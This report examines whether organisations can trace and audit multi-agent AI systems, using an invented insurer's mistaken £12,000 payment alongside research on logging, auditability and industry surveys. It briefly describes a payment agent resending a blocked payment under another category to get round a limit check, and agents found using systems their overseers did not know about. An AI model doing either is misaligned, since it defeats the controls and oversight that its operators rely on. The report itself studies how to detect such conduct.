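# Can organisations trace their AI agents? Logging, observability tools and staff in the governance of multi-agent systems

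## Agents, logs and traces: the background

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, use a tool, see the result and continue. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that pass work or messages to one another. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. When several agents share a job, someone will eventually have to find out which agent did what, on whose authority and with what result. That information has to come from logs, which are time-stamped records of events in a system. A common worry is that many organisations lack the logs, or the tools and staff to use them.

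### Agents and systems of agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, divides an agent's loop into planning, acting and observing. It does not count a single prompt or a fixed sequence of model calls as an agent. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input, while the scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. The model itself keeps no log, so any record of its work comes from code that programmers write to produce one, called instrumentation.

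The loop also makes a missing record hard to replace. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can often reproduce the fault by giving it the same input. An agent may act differently when given the same input again, so a record made during the original run may be the only evidence of what it did.

Agents can affect one another through a structured call between programs, a message in plain English or a file that both can open. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task or information to another. An organisation may run many copies of one agent at once, each with its own working context, so even if it knows that "the assessment agent" made an error, it may still have dozens of copies to check.

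Businesses have reason to connect agents when a task spans several departments. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give the example of hiring, where a personnel agent has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up access and a finance agent that sets up pay. They also warn that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. Multi-agent systems were still uncommon in mid-2026. After consulting insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, Reid and colleagues reported that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that start extra agents for parts of a job. When companies did chain agents together, one agent typically passed the case to the next with no further exchange between them.

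### A claim for £1,200

An insurer might use a chain of that kind to handle claims. A triage agent reads new claims and their supporting documents and sorts them. An assessment agent checks the policy and decides how much to pay. A payment agent instructs the bank. Claims under £2,000 go through without human review, and the insurer's rules require a person to approve any payment above £5,000. A customer claims £1,200 for a water-damaged floor, and the insurer pays £12,000.

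The customer receives the same £12,000 wherever the extra nought was added, so the payment alone does not show which step went wrong. The triage agent may have misread a scanned invoice, or read it correctly and passed on the wrong figure. The assessment agent may have decided on the wrong sum. The payment agent may have received the right sum and sent the wrong one.

The invented insurer's arrangement has real counterparts. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes seven agents that handle small claims in Australia for food spoiled in a power cut. One plans the work, and others check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. An audit agent then summarises all the decisions for a member of staff, who decides on the payment. The invented insurer has dropped the staff decision for small claims. Some real claims are also paid without one.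 Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims went through fully automated processing in 2025.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Software engineers distinguish three kinds of data that a running system can emit. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes shared standards for instrumentation, and the definitions in its *Observability primer* fit the insurance case well.

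A log entry is a time-stamped message from one component, such as a line recording that the payment agent sent £12,000 at 14:02. On its own, it usually lacks context and may not link the payment to the invoice or the assessment. A metric is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as the error rate or the average payout per hour. One bad payment among thousands would barely change it. A trace follows a single request through every component that handled it. It is made up of spans, each of which records the name, start, end and details of one operation.

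The components of the insurer's system run as separate programs, perhaps on separate machines, and each writes its own spans. What joins them is context propagation, the passing of the trace's identifier along with each call. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* sets out the basic move between two services, and for the claim it would go like this:

1. The customer submits the form. The claims website creates a trace ID for this piece of work and opens the first span, the root span, which has no parent.
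2. The website calls the triage agent and sends two identifiers with the call: the trace ID and the ID of its own span.
3. The triage agent's instrumentation opens a new span. It copies the trace ID, creates a fresh span ID and enters the website's span as the parent. Each model call or tool call that the agent makes gets a span of its own beneath this one.
4. The triage agent hands over to the assessment agent and sends the trace ID with the ID of its current span. The assessment agent does the same when it calls the payment agent, and the payment agent when it calls the bank.
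5. Every component sends its spans to a common store. Software there collects those with the same trace ID and uses the parent IDs to arrange them as a tree.

Engineers of large web services developed the tracing method well before language-model agents existed. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's version, which uses the same trees, spans and parent links. The main branch of the tree for the £12,000 claim would hold five spans, with model calls and tool calls branching from them.

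| Span | Parent | Component | Records it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Claims website | The form, the uploaded invoice, the customer's identity, the time of arrival |
| B | A | Triage agent | The text that went into the model, the model's answer, the amount it extracted, the handoff message it sent |
| C | B | Assessment agent | The handoff message it received, the policy lookup and its result, any reasoning text, the amount it approved |
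| D | C | Payment agent | The request it received, the permission it used, the check against the £5,000 rule, the instruction it sent |
| E | D | Bank interface | The amount, the account, the time, the confirmation number |

With all five, an investigator could read down the amounts to find where £12,000 first appears. The method fails if any link is missing. If the triage agent leaves its handoff as a plain note in a shared queue, without the trace ID, the assessment agent starts a new trace, and the insurer has two fragments that someone must match by claim number or time.

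Agents leave records that ordinary services do not. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging tool that sorts these records into three groups. Operational records log the start of each step the agent takes, then its completion or error. Cognitive records contain the prompts, the answers and any reasoning text the model produced. Contextual records cover interactions with outside systems, such as a query to the policy database. All three share one trace ID, so an investigator can compare the assessment agent's stated reasons with the query it ran.

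Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, describe an agent's log as semi-structured, because the instrumentation fixes the identifiers, span types and parent links but the content is mostly free text. A program can easily add up the timings in a million spans, but a person or a model has to read the text to find the sentence in which £1,200 became £12,000. The paper also distinguishes three levels at which developers can record: the whole run, the single call to a model or tool, and the communication between agents. An insurer that logged only model calls would have a record of each agent's answers but not of the messages between agents.

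### Observing, monitoring and auditing

Several people will want different explanations of the £12,000. The claims manager would ask which component introduced the error, how many other claims it has affected since, and whether anyone can stop it now. A regulator would ask whether the insurer had a rule for large payments, whether the system followed it, who is responsible for the breach, and how anyone can know that the records have not been changed. The customer would ask why the sum was wrong, whether the insurer will want the money back, who will put it right, and who has seen the documents.

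Monitoring helps with only a little of this. It means watching measures chosen in advance and raising an alarm when one passes a threshold. The claim would have triggered an alert on payments over £10,000 within seconds, but not one on payments over £20,000.

Observability is a broader concept. It is how well people can understand a system's behaviour, including behaviour nobody foresaw, from the data the system emits while running. Most of the manager's questions are about unforeseen behaviour.

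The regulator needs auditability, which means that the surviving records are enough to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces an auditor's work to these three questions. It treats accountability as the goal, auditability as the system property that makes it reachable, and auditing as the work of reaching it.

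Good observability may not give an auditor everything. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names but omit who requested or approved an action. Dapper illustrates the gap, because its designers built it for engineers with performance problems. It kept only a fraction of all traces, and Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands was enough for many common uses. To protect privacy, it also stored the names of calls without their contents. Both choices make sense for an engineer looking for a slow server. In the insurance claim, however, the relevant trace would probably not have been kept. If it had, it would show a call to the payment agent but not the amount.

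Observability and auditability also differ in how long records must be kept and whether they need protection against tampering. The retention period is how long an organisation keeps its records, and for how much of that time staff can search them immediately. An engineer fixing a current fault has little use for traces from months ago, but a regulator may ask for them. An auditor may also want a tamper-evident log, which is built so that people can detect later changes. Auditability does not guarantee observability either, because a complete, tamper-evident archive that takes a month to search would satisfy the regulator but would not help a manager who has to stop the next payment.

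### Four practices that depend on records

Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices that become harder when agents work together: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. They explicitly list execution logs only among the things attribution relies on. For the other three, they list permission sets, monitoring and testing, but confirming that agents stayed within their permissions or passed a test also requires some record of what they did.

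Attribution assigns an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it and to their principal, the person or organisation on whose authority they acted. It requires a record of the whole chain of actions, including handoffs and intermediate results, that identifies each running copy of an agent and links it to a named owner. If the payment agent works through an account that several teams share, the insurer may find the faulty step and still not know who is responsible for it. Even a perfect trace cannot attribute every harm to a particular agent. Reid and colleagues describe harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, and these can be traced only to the whole group of agents.

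Authorisation ensures that each agent acts within a mandate, but this is difficult when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the assessment agent may approve up to £2,000 and the payment agent may send up to £50,000. If the payment agent treats any request from a fellow agent as legitimate, the assessment agent can in effect spend more than its own limit. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. To detect it afterwards, the insurer needs the delegation chain, which runs from the person who authorised the task, through each agent, to the tool that carried it out. It also needs the permissions in force at each step, because someone may have changed or withdrawn them during the task.

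To oversee agents, people have to see and understand what the agents are doing in time to intervene. A log that reaches the reviewer the morning after a payment can still be used for attribution, but it comes too late to stop the payment. Even when each agent's log is readable, the reasons for a decision may be scattered across several logs, so the reviewer has to piece them together. Volume makes this worse, since people who face a long queue of approvals tend to approve by reflex. Software therefore has to gather and condense the records first, and reviewers need few enough of them to think about each one.

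Evaluation establishes whether a system is fit for purpose, before launch and throughout its life. Testing agents one at a time cannot establish this, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, if one agent writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, they could process some claims using the wrong dates. Evaluators need traces of complete runs under realistic conditions, and then traces from live operation to check how well the tests predicted actual performance.

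### Three possible shortages

Reid and colleagues think that the main barrier to using agents safely is increasingly "governance readiness", meaning whether an organisation's ability to govern keeps up with the complexity of its agents. A more specific version of this view, which is easier to test, is that many organisations cannot govern their multi-agent systems because they cannot trace what the agents did. This could be because they lack the logs, the tools or the people to do so.

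The insurer may lack records. Perhaps nobody instrumented the handoff between triage and assessment, or the system deleted the trace before the customer complained. This shortage is the hardest to fix, because buying tools or hiring staff later cannot recover a message that the system did not keep.

The organisation may instead lack tools. The records exist, but they are spread across four systems that share no trace ID and cannot be searched together. An investigator could piece together what happened to the claim in two weeks of full-time work, but that is too slow if there are thirty such claims a week.

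An organisation may instead lack the right staff. The insurer might have a complete, searchable trace of the £12,000 payment but nobody assigned to read it. Or the person responsible might be unable to interpret what an agent wrote, or have no power to switch the payment agent off.

A shortage of logs needs a different remedy from a shortage of staff, but the two are easy to confuse from outside. For example, an insurer with too few staff may report in a survey that it has no usable logs when nobody there has checked what the system stores.

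## What a record must contain to answer a question about an agent system

Whether an organisation has enough logs depends on the questions it must answer with them. An insurer could hold millions of log entries and still not know whether anyone approved the £12,000 payment. Nian and colleagues give a general account of what a sufficient record contains, working backwards from the verdict an auditor has to deliver to the evidence behind it.

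### A verdict in five parts

They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. A full verdict on the insurance claim might be that the payment agent sent £12,000 at 14:02 (s), on its first attempt and after a handoff from the assessment agent (c), and that this broke the rule on large payments (ν) and followed an instruction traced back to the head of claims (r), as recorded in a signed log (σ).

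Each part depends on a different property of the record, and each property has two measures.

| Condition | Part of the verdict | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Total length of the phases it omits |
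| Policy checkability | ν | Share of policies that the record can settle | Time between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | r | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever authorised them | Average length of the chain an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | σ | A four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed | Time it takes to verify the record |

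Action recoverability concerns the actions that a policy might cover, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and delegations, not everything that happens inside the model. The two measures can give very different results. If the payment agent's log has a line for every payment but each line contains only "bank tool called", it records every action but almost none of the useful fields.

Lifecycle coverage concerns retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. Suppose a limit check blocked the £12,000 payment, and the payment agent then sent it again under a different category. A log of only successful calls would show one ordinary payment, so an auditor could not tell that the agent may have been trying to get round the check. A record that shows nine phases out of ten may have lost one step or a thousand. The main measure can hide this difference, and the second measure is meant to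 detect it.

Policy checkability covers only rules that a program can check against fields in the record, such as "payments above £5,000 need prior human approval" but not "treat customers fairly". Each check has three possible results: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to tell.

To attribute responsibility, an auditor traces the delegation chain backwards from the component that acted. An action counts towards the main measure only if the auditor can trace the chain to its origin. If the log records that the payment agent called the bank but not who asked it to, the payment does not count.

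The levels of evidence integrity differ in what an outsider can detect. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. A signature lets a third party verify the log without relying on the insurer's own system. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation for the other four conditions, because an auditor has no reason to believe even a complete record if anyone could have edited it. Signing a log late does not fix this, because the signature covers only the period after signing.

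### One missing field

The framework's most useful result is a proposition about missing fields. A verdict on a rule requires every field the rule depends on, though those fields can come from different recorded steps. If one of those fields is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable from that record. Logging more events does not make the rule decidable unless one of them carries the missing field.

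The insurer requires prior human approval for payments above £5,000. To check whether a payment followed this rule, an auditor needs to know the amount, when it was paid, who approved it, when they approved it, and what exactly they approved. The payment log might hold the claim number, the amount, the payee, the time and the agent's reasoning text, while staff give approvals in a pop-up window that writes nothing to any log. The auditor could then see that £12,000 was paid at 14:02, but not whether anyone had approved it beforehand.

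This record fits two histories, one in which a claims manager clicked "approve" at 13:55 and one in which nobody did. Any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, so "complied" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that when two possible histories leave identical records and a claim is true in only one, a sound method must return "undecidable". Logging more bank calls would not help the insurer distinguish the two histories.

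Now suppose the pop-up does write an approval entry. The verdict then depends on what the entry contains.

| Approval entry for the £12,000 payment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claims manager, 13:55, £12,000 to this customer | Complied |
| Claims manager, 14:10, £12,000 to this customer | Violated, because approval came after payment |
| Claims manager, 13:55, £1,200 to this customer | Violated, if approval must cover the amount |
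| Account "claims-svc-2", 13:55, £12,000 to this customer | Undecidable, because the account may belong to a person or an agent |
| No entry, and the approval log is complete | Violated |
| No entry, and the approval log may have gaps | Undecidable |

An entry like the one for £1,200 is likely in practice, because the person may have seen the correct figure before an agent changed it. Zhao therefore requires the evidence to tie an approval to the exact details of the action. In the paper's teaching case, a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment through an authorisation server. The approval must name the recipient and the file. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the server's complete log held no matching approval, so the email broke the rule.

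The ambiguous service account illustrates a criterion that Janssen (2026) proposes in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* for questions of fact about particular events. A record can answer such a question only if it classifies the events in the rule's terms and contains the relation on which the answer depends. In the insurer's rule, "human" is a classification, and "prior" is a relation between the approval and the payment. Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a record can meet it and still be false. The criterion also leads to the prediction that logging more without adding classifications and relations will help less and less. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with progressively richer records, but it has no published results yet.

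The proposition is too strong in one respect. Under it, a missing field makes the whole rule undecidable, yet the rule does not require approval for a payment of £1,200, so that payment complies whatever the field would have held. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) had already dealt with this problem for American medical privacy rules in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. Their method marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown. A program settles as much of the rule as it can and returns a residual policy containing only the parts that depend on unknown facts.

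If the insurer made 10,000 payments last month and 60 exceeded £5,000, the program would clear 9,940 and return 60 specific questions, such as whether anyone approved payment 7,318 before it went out. Staff could phone the managers concerned to find out. For the medical rules, Garg and colleagues estimated that a program with suitable logs could settle every basic fact in 17 of 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the basic facts in another 24. Much of the rest required human judgement, for example on whether a hospital believed a death to be suspicious.

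The proposition also does not hold in reverse, since a record can contain the required field and still not answer the question. If the log has an approval field but someone filled it in for only one payment, the pooled record contains the field but doesn't show whether any other large payment was approved.

### When the cause stays unknown

An auditor may establish that the £12,000 payment broke the rule but not which agent caused it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this kind of attribution fails. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

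More logging fixes an incomplete record only for future claims. An insurer that didn't log the handoff between triage and assessment can start tomorrow, but it can't recover last month's messages unless they left a trace elsewhere.

Even when the log records every step, it may be unclear which one was decisive. Suppose the triage agent misread an invoice and passed on "£12,000 (invoice blurred, please check)". The assessment agent ignored the warning because the policy covered far more than that, and someone had set the payment agent's check for unusual amounts to trigger at £15,000. An investigator could reasonably blame the misreading, the ignored warning or the lax limit.

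Reid and colleagues treat this, too, as a matter of better record-keeping, which is partly right. They recommend that developers log what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. This might show whether the assessment agent took account of the warning, though not conclusively, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what it acts on. But if the record is complete, adding to it mostly gives the investigator more to read, and better-organised handoffs and search tools would help more. The investigator also has to decide what "decisive" means, which cannot be settled from the log.

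A failure may have no single decisive step for a log to record. Suppose the triage agent marks storm claims as urgent, the assessment agent accepts photographs instead of receipts for urgent claims, and the payment agent pays urgent claims before the overnight fraud check. Each practice is sensible after a storm, but together they let through a run of false claims. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss, so there is no good reason to single one out as decisive. A full record would identify only the group of agents that took part.

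For such cases the insurer needs to decide in advance who is accountable for what. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. The insurer must also be able to trace an agent to its owner, which can fail if one agent serves several departments and nobody records whose task it was doing.

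### Are all five conditions necessary?

Nian and colleagues derive the five conditions from the five parts of the verdict, which makes them necessary for a verdict of that form almost by definition. In support, they argue that each condition can fail while the other four hold. They also consider adding timeliness, interpretability and privacy. They argue that the delay in detecting violations already covers timeliness, and that the survival of fields largely covers interpretability. They class privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence. They concede that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough.

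Many real questions do not need a five-part verdict. A claims manager who wants to prevent the next wrong payment needs to know what happened and in what context, but does not need a signed log. Even a finding on compliance may need less than the framework implies. Zhao proves that a single authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim such as "a person approves every payment above £5,000". The auditor needs only reliable evidence of one payment above that amount and a complete approval log with no entry for it, even if the records of many other payments are missing. Broad coverage matters much more for supporting the claim, because the insurer has to rule out any unrecorded payment that broke the rule.

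Completeness is the best candidate for a sixth condition. Hash chains and signatures protect the entries that exist, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Nian and colleagues place missing events under action recoverability, which they measure mainly by dividing the number of relevant actions in the record by the number that took place. Researchers can calculate this in an experiment because they know what the agents did, but an auditor who has only the log needs another source to know how many actions took place.

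Zhao builds on the earlier framework and makes this explicit by asking for evidence written by neither the agent nor the team that runs it. Agent frameworks don't usually provide such evidence by default. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark for agent records, audited sixteen frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. The five conditions cover completeness, but an auditor cannot measure it without a second source.

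### Who sets the thresholds?

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven measures reach their thresholds: both measures for actions, both for phases, and the main measure for each of the other conditions. They leave the thresholds to each deployment and acknowledge that they give no empirical guidance on choosing them. The formal definition therefore allows an insurer, for example, to set the integrity threshold at the lowest level, where a log that anyone can edit would pass.

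A percentage threshold also treats all actions alike. If the insurer requires 99% of its 10,000 monthly payments to appear in the record, 100 can be missing, and those could include all 60 payments above £5,000. A threshold makes more sense when it applies to a particular rule, such as a complete record of every payment above £5,000 and a looser standard for the rest.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao borrows a partial answer from financial auditing. Before anyone reads the records, the operator and the auditor agree on the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This stops an organisation from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, though it does not determine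 which threshold is right.

### Did it not happen, or did nobody record it?

The last two rows of the approval table differ only in whether the approval log is complete, but that difference changes the verdict from "violated" to "undecidable". Nian and colleagues leave this problem open. Their measure of lifecycle coverage does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred without a record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary. If the log showed that the approval step opened at 13:54 and closed a minute later with no approver, the empty field would be evidence that nobody gave approval.

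Some unknowns are easier to resolve than others. Garg and colleagues distinguish facts that call for human judgement, facts about the future, facts held at another site, and past moments for which the log has no entry. If an insurer's approvals are in another department's system, the insurer can merge the two logs. If a rule gives staff 30 days to act, the auditor can wait. A past moment with no entry is harder, because the auditor must first establish that the log would have recorded anything that happened then.

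One way to ensure that a record is complete is to allow an action only after the decision behind it has been recorded. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before a crash erases the last few seconds of the database. The hash chain still verifies because losing the latest entries only shortens it, so nothing shows that a refund is missing. Shaw studied a gate that avoids this by saving each decision permanently before it answers the agent. In 70 runs with injected faults, covering about 156,000 requests, every decision that the gate returned was in the log.

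If the payment agent can reach the bank only through such a gate, and stops whenever the gate does not respond, a missing entry means that the gate allowed no payment. By default, however, the product that Shaw tested lets the agent's call go ahead when the gate does not respond, and the software leaves a marker for the gap. A log entry showing that an action was allowed also does not prove that it happened, because over 4,500 decisions reached the agent's software after its two-second deadline.

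A second record from an independent source can show whether the log missed an event or recorded one that did not happen. The insurer already has such a record for payments, because the bank keeps its own list of transfers. The insurer can compare that list with the log to find payments that were never logged and logged payments that did not go through. Approvals and handoffs have no second record unless the insurer arranges for a separate system to keep one.

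Even when every log has gaps, it may be possible to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method statisticians use to count hidden populations. Suppose the agents' traces show 80 changes to claim files, the claims database shows 90, and 72 appear in both. The database recorded 72 of the 80 traced changes, or 90%. If it recorded the same share of all changes, there were 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 in total. The two sources together list 98 different changes, so about two are missing from both.

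The calculation assumes that a change missing from one source is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. In a live test where logging components crashed and restarted, Theodoro's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 runs with damaged data. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state of the system could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so its width would give little sign of the error. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing changes, and would not show whether one of the two missing changes turned £1,200 into £12,000.

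If none of these methods is available, someone has to bear the uncertainty. Zhao considers a firm that moved its storage and lost the log that should have held an approval. Zhao concludes that reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have existed. Losing the log is a separate record-keeping failure. An insurer can write this distinction into its rules by requiring staff to approve every payment above £5,000 and to keep the record of approval for a fixed period. A missing record would then breach the second requirement, even if nobody can establish whether the insurer met the first.

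## What organisations say in surveys

Since August 2025, companies, universities and professional associations have asked several thousand people whether their organisations can govern, monitor or trace AI agents. The share who say they can ranges from about a fifth to nearly all. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and the respondents.

### Mature governance

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 3,235 leaders at director level or above in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and the rest elsewhere in the business. Every organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use.

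Many of the four in five companies without mature governance may have had few agents to govern. When asked "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?", 77% of the same leaders said minimally or not at all. Deloitte does not break down one answer by the other, so it is unclear how many of the 23% that used agents at least moderately lacked mature governance. The share could be anywhere from less than one in ten, if every company with mature governance was in that group, to all of them, if none was.

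Deloitte prints the wording of most of its questions, but not of this one, and does not define "mature". A leader might say yes because the company has a committee and a written policy, even if nobody there could trace a payment. Deloitte recommends audit trails that capture the full chain of an agent's actions, but does not say how many companies keep them. It also reports, from one of its interviews, that an AI leader discovered the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running. Without such an inventory, a company cannot tell which agents it should be logging.

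A university survey produced a similar figure and supports a firmer conclusion. Anandarajan (2026), a professor at Drexel University, reports that its business school surveyed more than 500 data professionals and found that 41% of organisations used agents in their daily operations, while 27% considered their governance mature enough to monitor and manage them effectively. Even if every organisation with mature governance used agents daily, about a third of the daily users would lack it. However, "mature" is still undefined, and the respondents were again judging their own organisations.

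### Tracing and monitoring

Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI, asked the most direct question about tracing. Its *Agents in Production* (2026) covers 260 people who build agents or lead that work at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026), the company's own account of the results, reports that 47% of builders (the engineers and architects in the sample) called their systems "easily traceable end-to-end when something goes wrong". It does not give the number of builders. If they made up half the sample, chance could move the result by about nine percentage points either way.

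Most builders said they had to combine several tools and logs or put in significant manual effort to trace a failure. This suggests that they have some logs and mainly lack convenient tools for joining them. The logs may still be incomplete, since an engineer can reach a plausible explanation without noticing that a handoff is missing. Builders were also more likely to learn of a problem from a customer complaint than from automated detection. Complaints would be a poor safeguard for the insurer, because a customer who receives £12,000 instead of £1,200 may not make one.

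Dynatrace, which sells observability software, commissioned a larger survey in November and December 2025. Its report, *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), covers 919 senior leaders involved in agent projects at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these leaders, 51% named technical challenges in managing and monitoring agents at scale as a barrier to putting them into production. From a more detailed list of technical barriers, 41% chose limited visibility into how agents make or carry out decisions, and 36% chose difficulty tracing the effects of unintended behaviour. Dynatrace does not state whether all 919 leaders answered the detailed list or only those who had named technical challenges. If it was only those leaders, the 41% would be about 21% of the whole sample.

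In the Dynatrace survey, 52% chose logging, metrics and traceability tools when asked how their organisations monitor agents, but only 27% chose "recording comprehensive logs and traces" when asked how they validate agents' work. Data quality checks (50%) and human review (47%) were much more common forms of validation. The results for logging can be consistent, since an insurer might use a logging tool to watch its payment agent's error rate without keeping a record full enough to check a particular decision. Some leaders may also have had decent logs but hesitated to call them comprehensive.

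*Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026), from New Relic, another seller of observability software, reports a survey of 2,575 IT and engineering staff. It found that a quarter of organisations had agents in production with no monitoring at all. Another quarter had not deployed agents or did not plan to monitor them. Because the survey combines these two groups, it is hard to say what share of agent users the unmonitored quarter represents. Organisations that do not monitor their agents could also still keep logs.

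In October 2026, Splunk, an observability company owned by Cisco, published *State of Observability 2026*, a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about half of them said their observability tools were not made for monitoring AI. According to *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026), 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 56% could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses. Measuring quality is harder than keeping a trace, because a complete trace of the insurance claim would contain the £12,000 figure but might not mark it as wrong.

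### Results that seem to clash

Digitalisation World's *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI* (2026) reports that 70% of organisations use observability to understand their agents' behaviour in real time, a much more reassuring figure. The article is about the Dynatrace survey, but Dynatrace's own report gives 69%, and only for the stage when an organisation is introducing its agents and connecting them to existing systems. For agents in operation, the figure is 57%. Dynatrace's list of uses at that stage includes saving computing resources, so an insurer could be counted in the 57% because it monitors the running costs of its payment agent, and still be unable to trace a wrong payment, which is what Monte Carlo asked about.

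Survey results differ more sharply on how many organisations do no monitoring. Only 1% of the leaders in Dynatrace's survey said that they did not monitor communication between agents, whereas New Relic found that a quarter of organisations did not monitor their agents at all. Dynatrace surveyed people in charge of agent projects, who have more reason than most to monitor their agents and to say that they do. Its list of monitoring methods was also broad, so a leader who measured only whether an agent finished its task, and how long it took, could tick a box and not be counted in the 1%.

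Grafana Labs, which also sells observability software, found the lowest share. Its *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports that 14% of more than 1,300 respondents used observability for language-model applications in production, up from 5% a year earlier. The 14% is a share of all respondents, including those whose organisations had no such applications, so it measures how widespread the practice was, not how well organisations that need it can do it. Grafana Labs calls the figure probably the least reliable statistic in the survey, because use of agents grew so quickly after the company collected the answers between October and January.

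| Survey | Result | What respondents reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekuj, for Monte Carlo | 47% of builders | Easy tracing from end to end after a failure | How many of the rest cannot trace one at all |
| Dynatrace | 57% | Some use of observability on agents in operation | Whether it covers decisions and handoffs |
| Dynatrace | 27% | Comprehensive logs and traces as a check on agents' work | Whether others keep such logs for another purpose |
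| Young, for New Relic | 25% | Agents in production without monitoring | Whether those agents still leave logs |
| Gibson, on Splunk | 56% | No way to measure qualities such as the accuracy of responses | Whether they can trace a response they know to be wrong |
| Grafana Labs | 14% | Observability for language-model applications in production | How many of the rest have such applications |

Surveys also mix up observing AI agents with using AI agents to observe ordinary software. Most of Grafana Labs' questions about AI concern the second, such as whether AI could help find the cause of an outage. Splunk asked about both. In its survey, 62% frequently used agents to work out why their systems had failed. Pogorelec cites this alongside the 56% who could not measure response quality, and concludes that more than half cannot tell whether the agents doing the diagnosis are right. But Gibson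 reports that the 56% figure concerns AI workloads in general, so it may not describe those diagnostic agents.

IBM's *Observability in the agentic era* (2026) cites a 2025 IBM study in which 45% of executives called lack of visibility a major obstacle to adopting agents, and then recommends observability software that itself contains agents. The 45% figure is about observing agents and is not evidence that adding more agents would improve visibility.

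### Sponsors and samples

Dynatrace, Monte Carlo, New Relic, Splunk, Grafana Labs and IBM all sell products for the problem that their surveys measure. A sponsor with an interest in the result can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, deciding which answers go in the headline and describing an ordinary difficulty as a crisis. Sekuj ends with a call for investment in end-to-end tracing, and Dynatrace with an offer of a free trial.

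Self-reporting may bias the results in the opposite direction, because leaders tend to know less about faults than the people who repair them. In Monte Carlo's survey, 58% of leaders but 46% of builders said that their organisation had agreed on written criteria for when an agent is ready for use. Among the most senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half had discovered an agent using data or systems that they did not know about. Deloitte and Dynatrace surveyed only leaders, so their respondents may have overrated their organisations.

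ISACA, a professional association for auditors, security specialists and related staff, sells training and certificates but not monitoring software, so its survey provides a useful check. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that, of more than 3,400 respondents worldwide, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed it could do so within an hour. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports that 39% of the poll's respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system.

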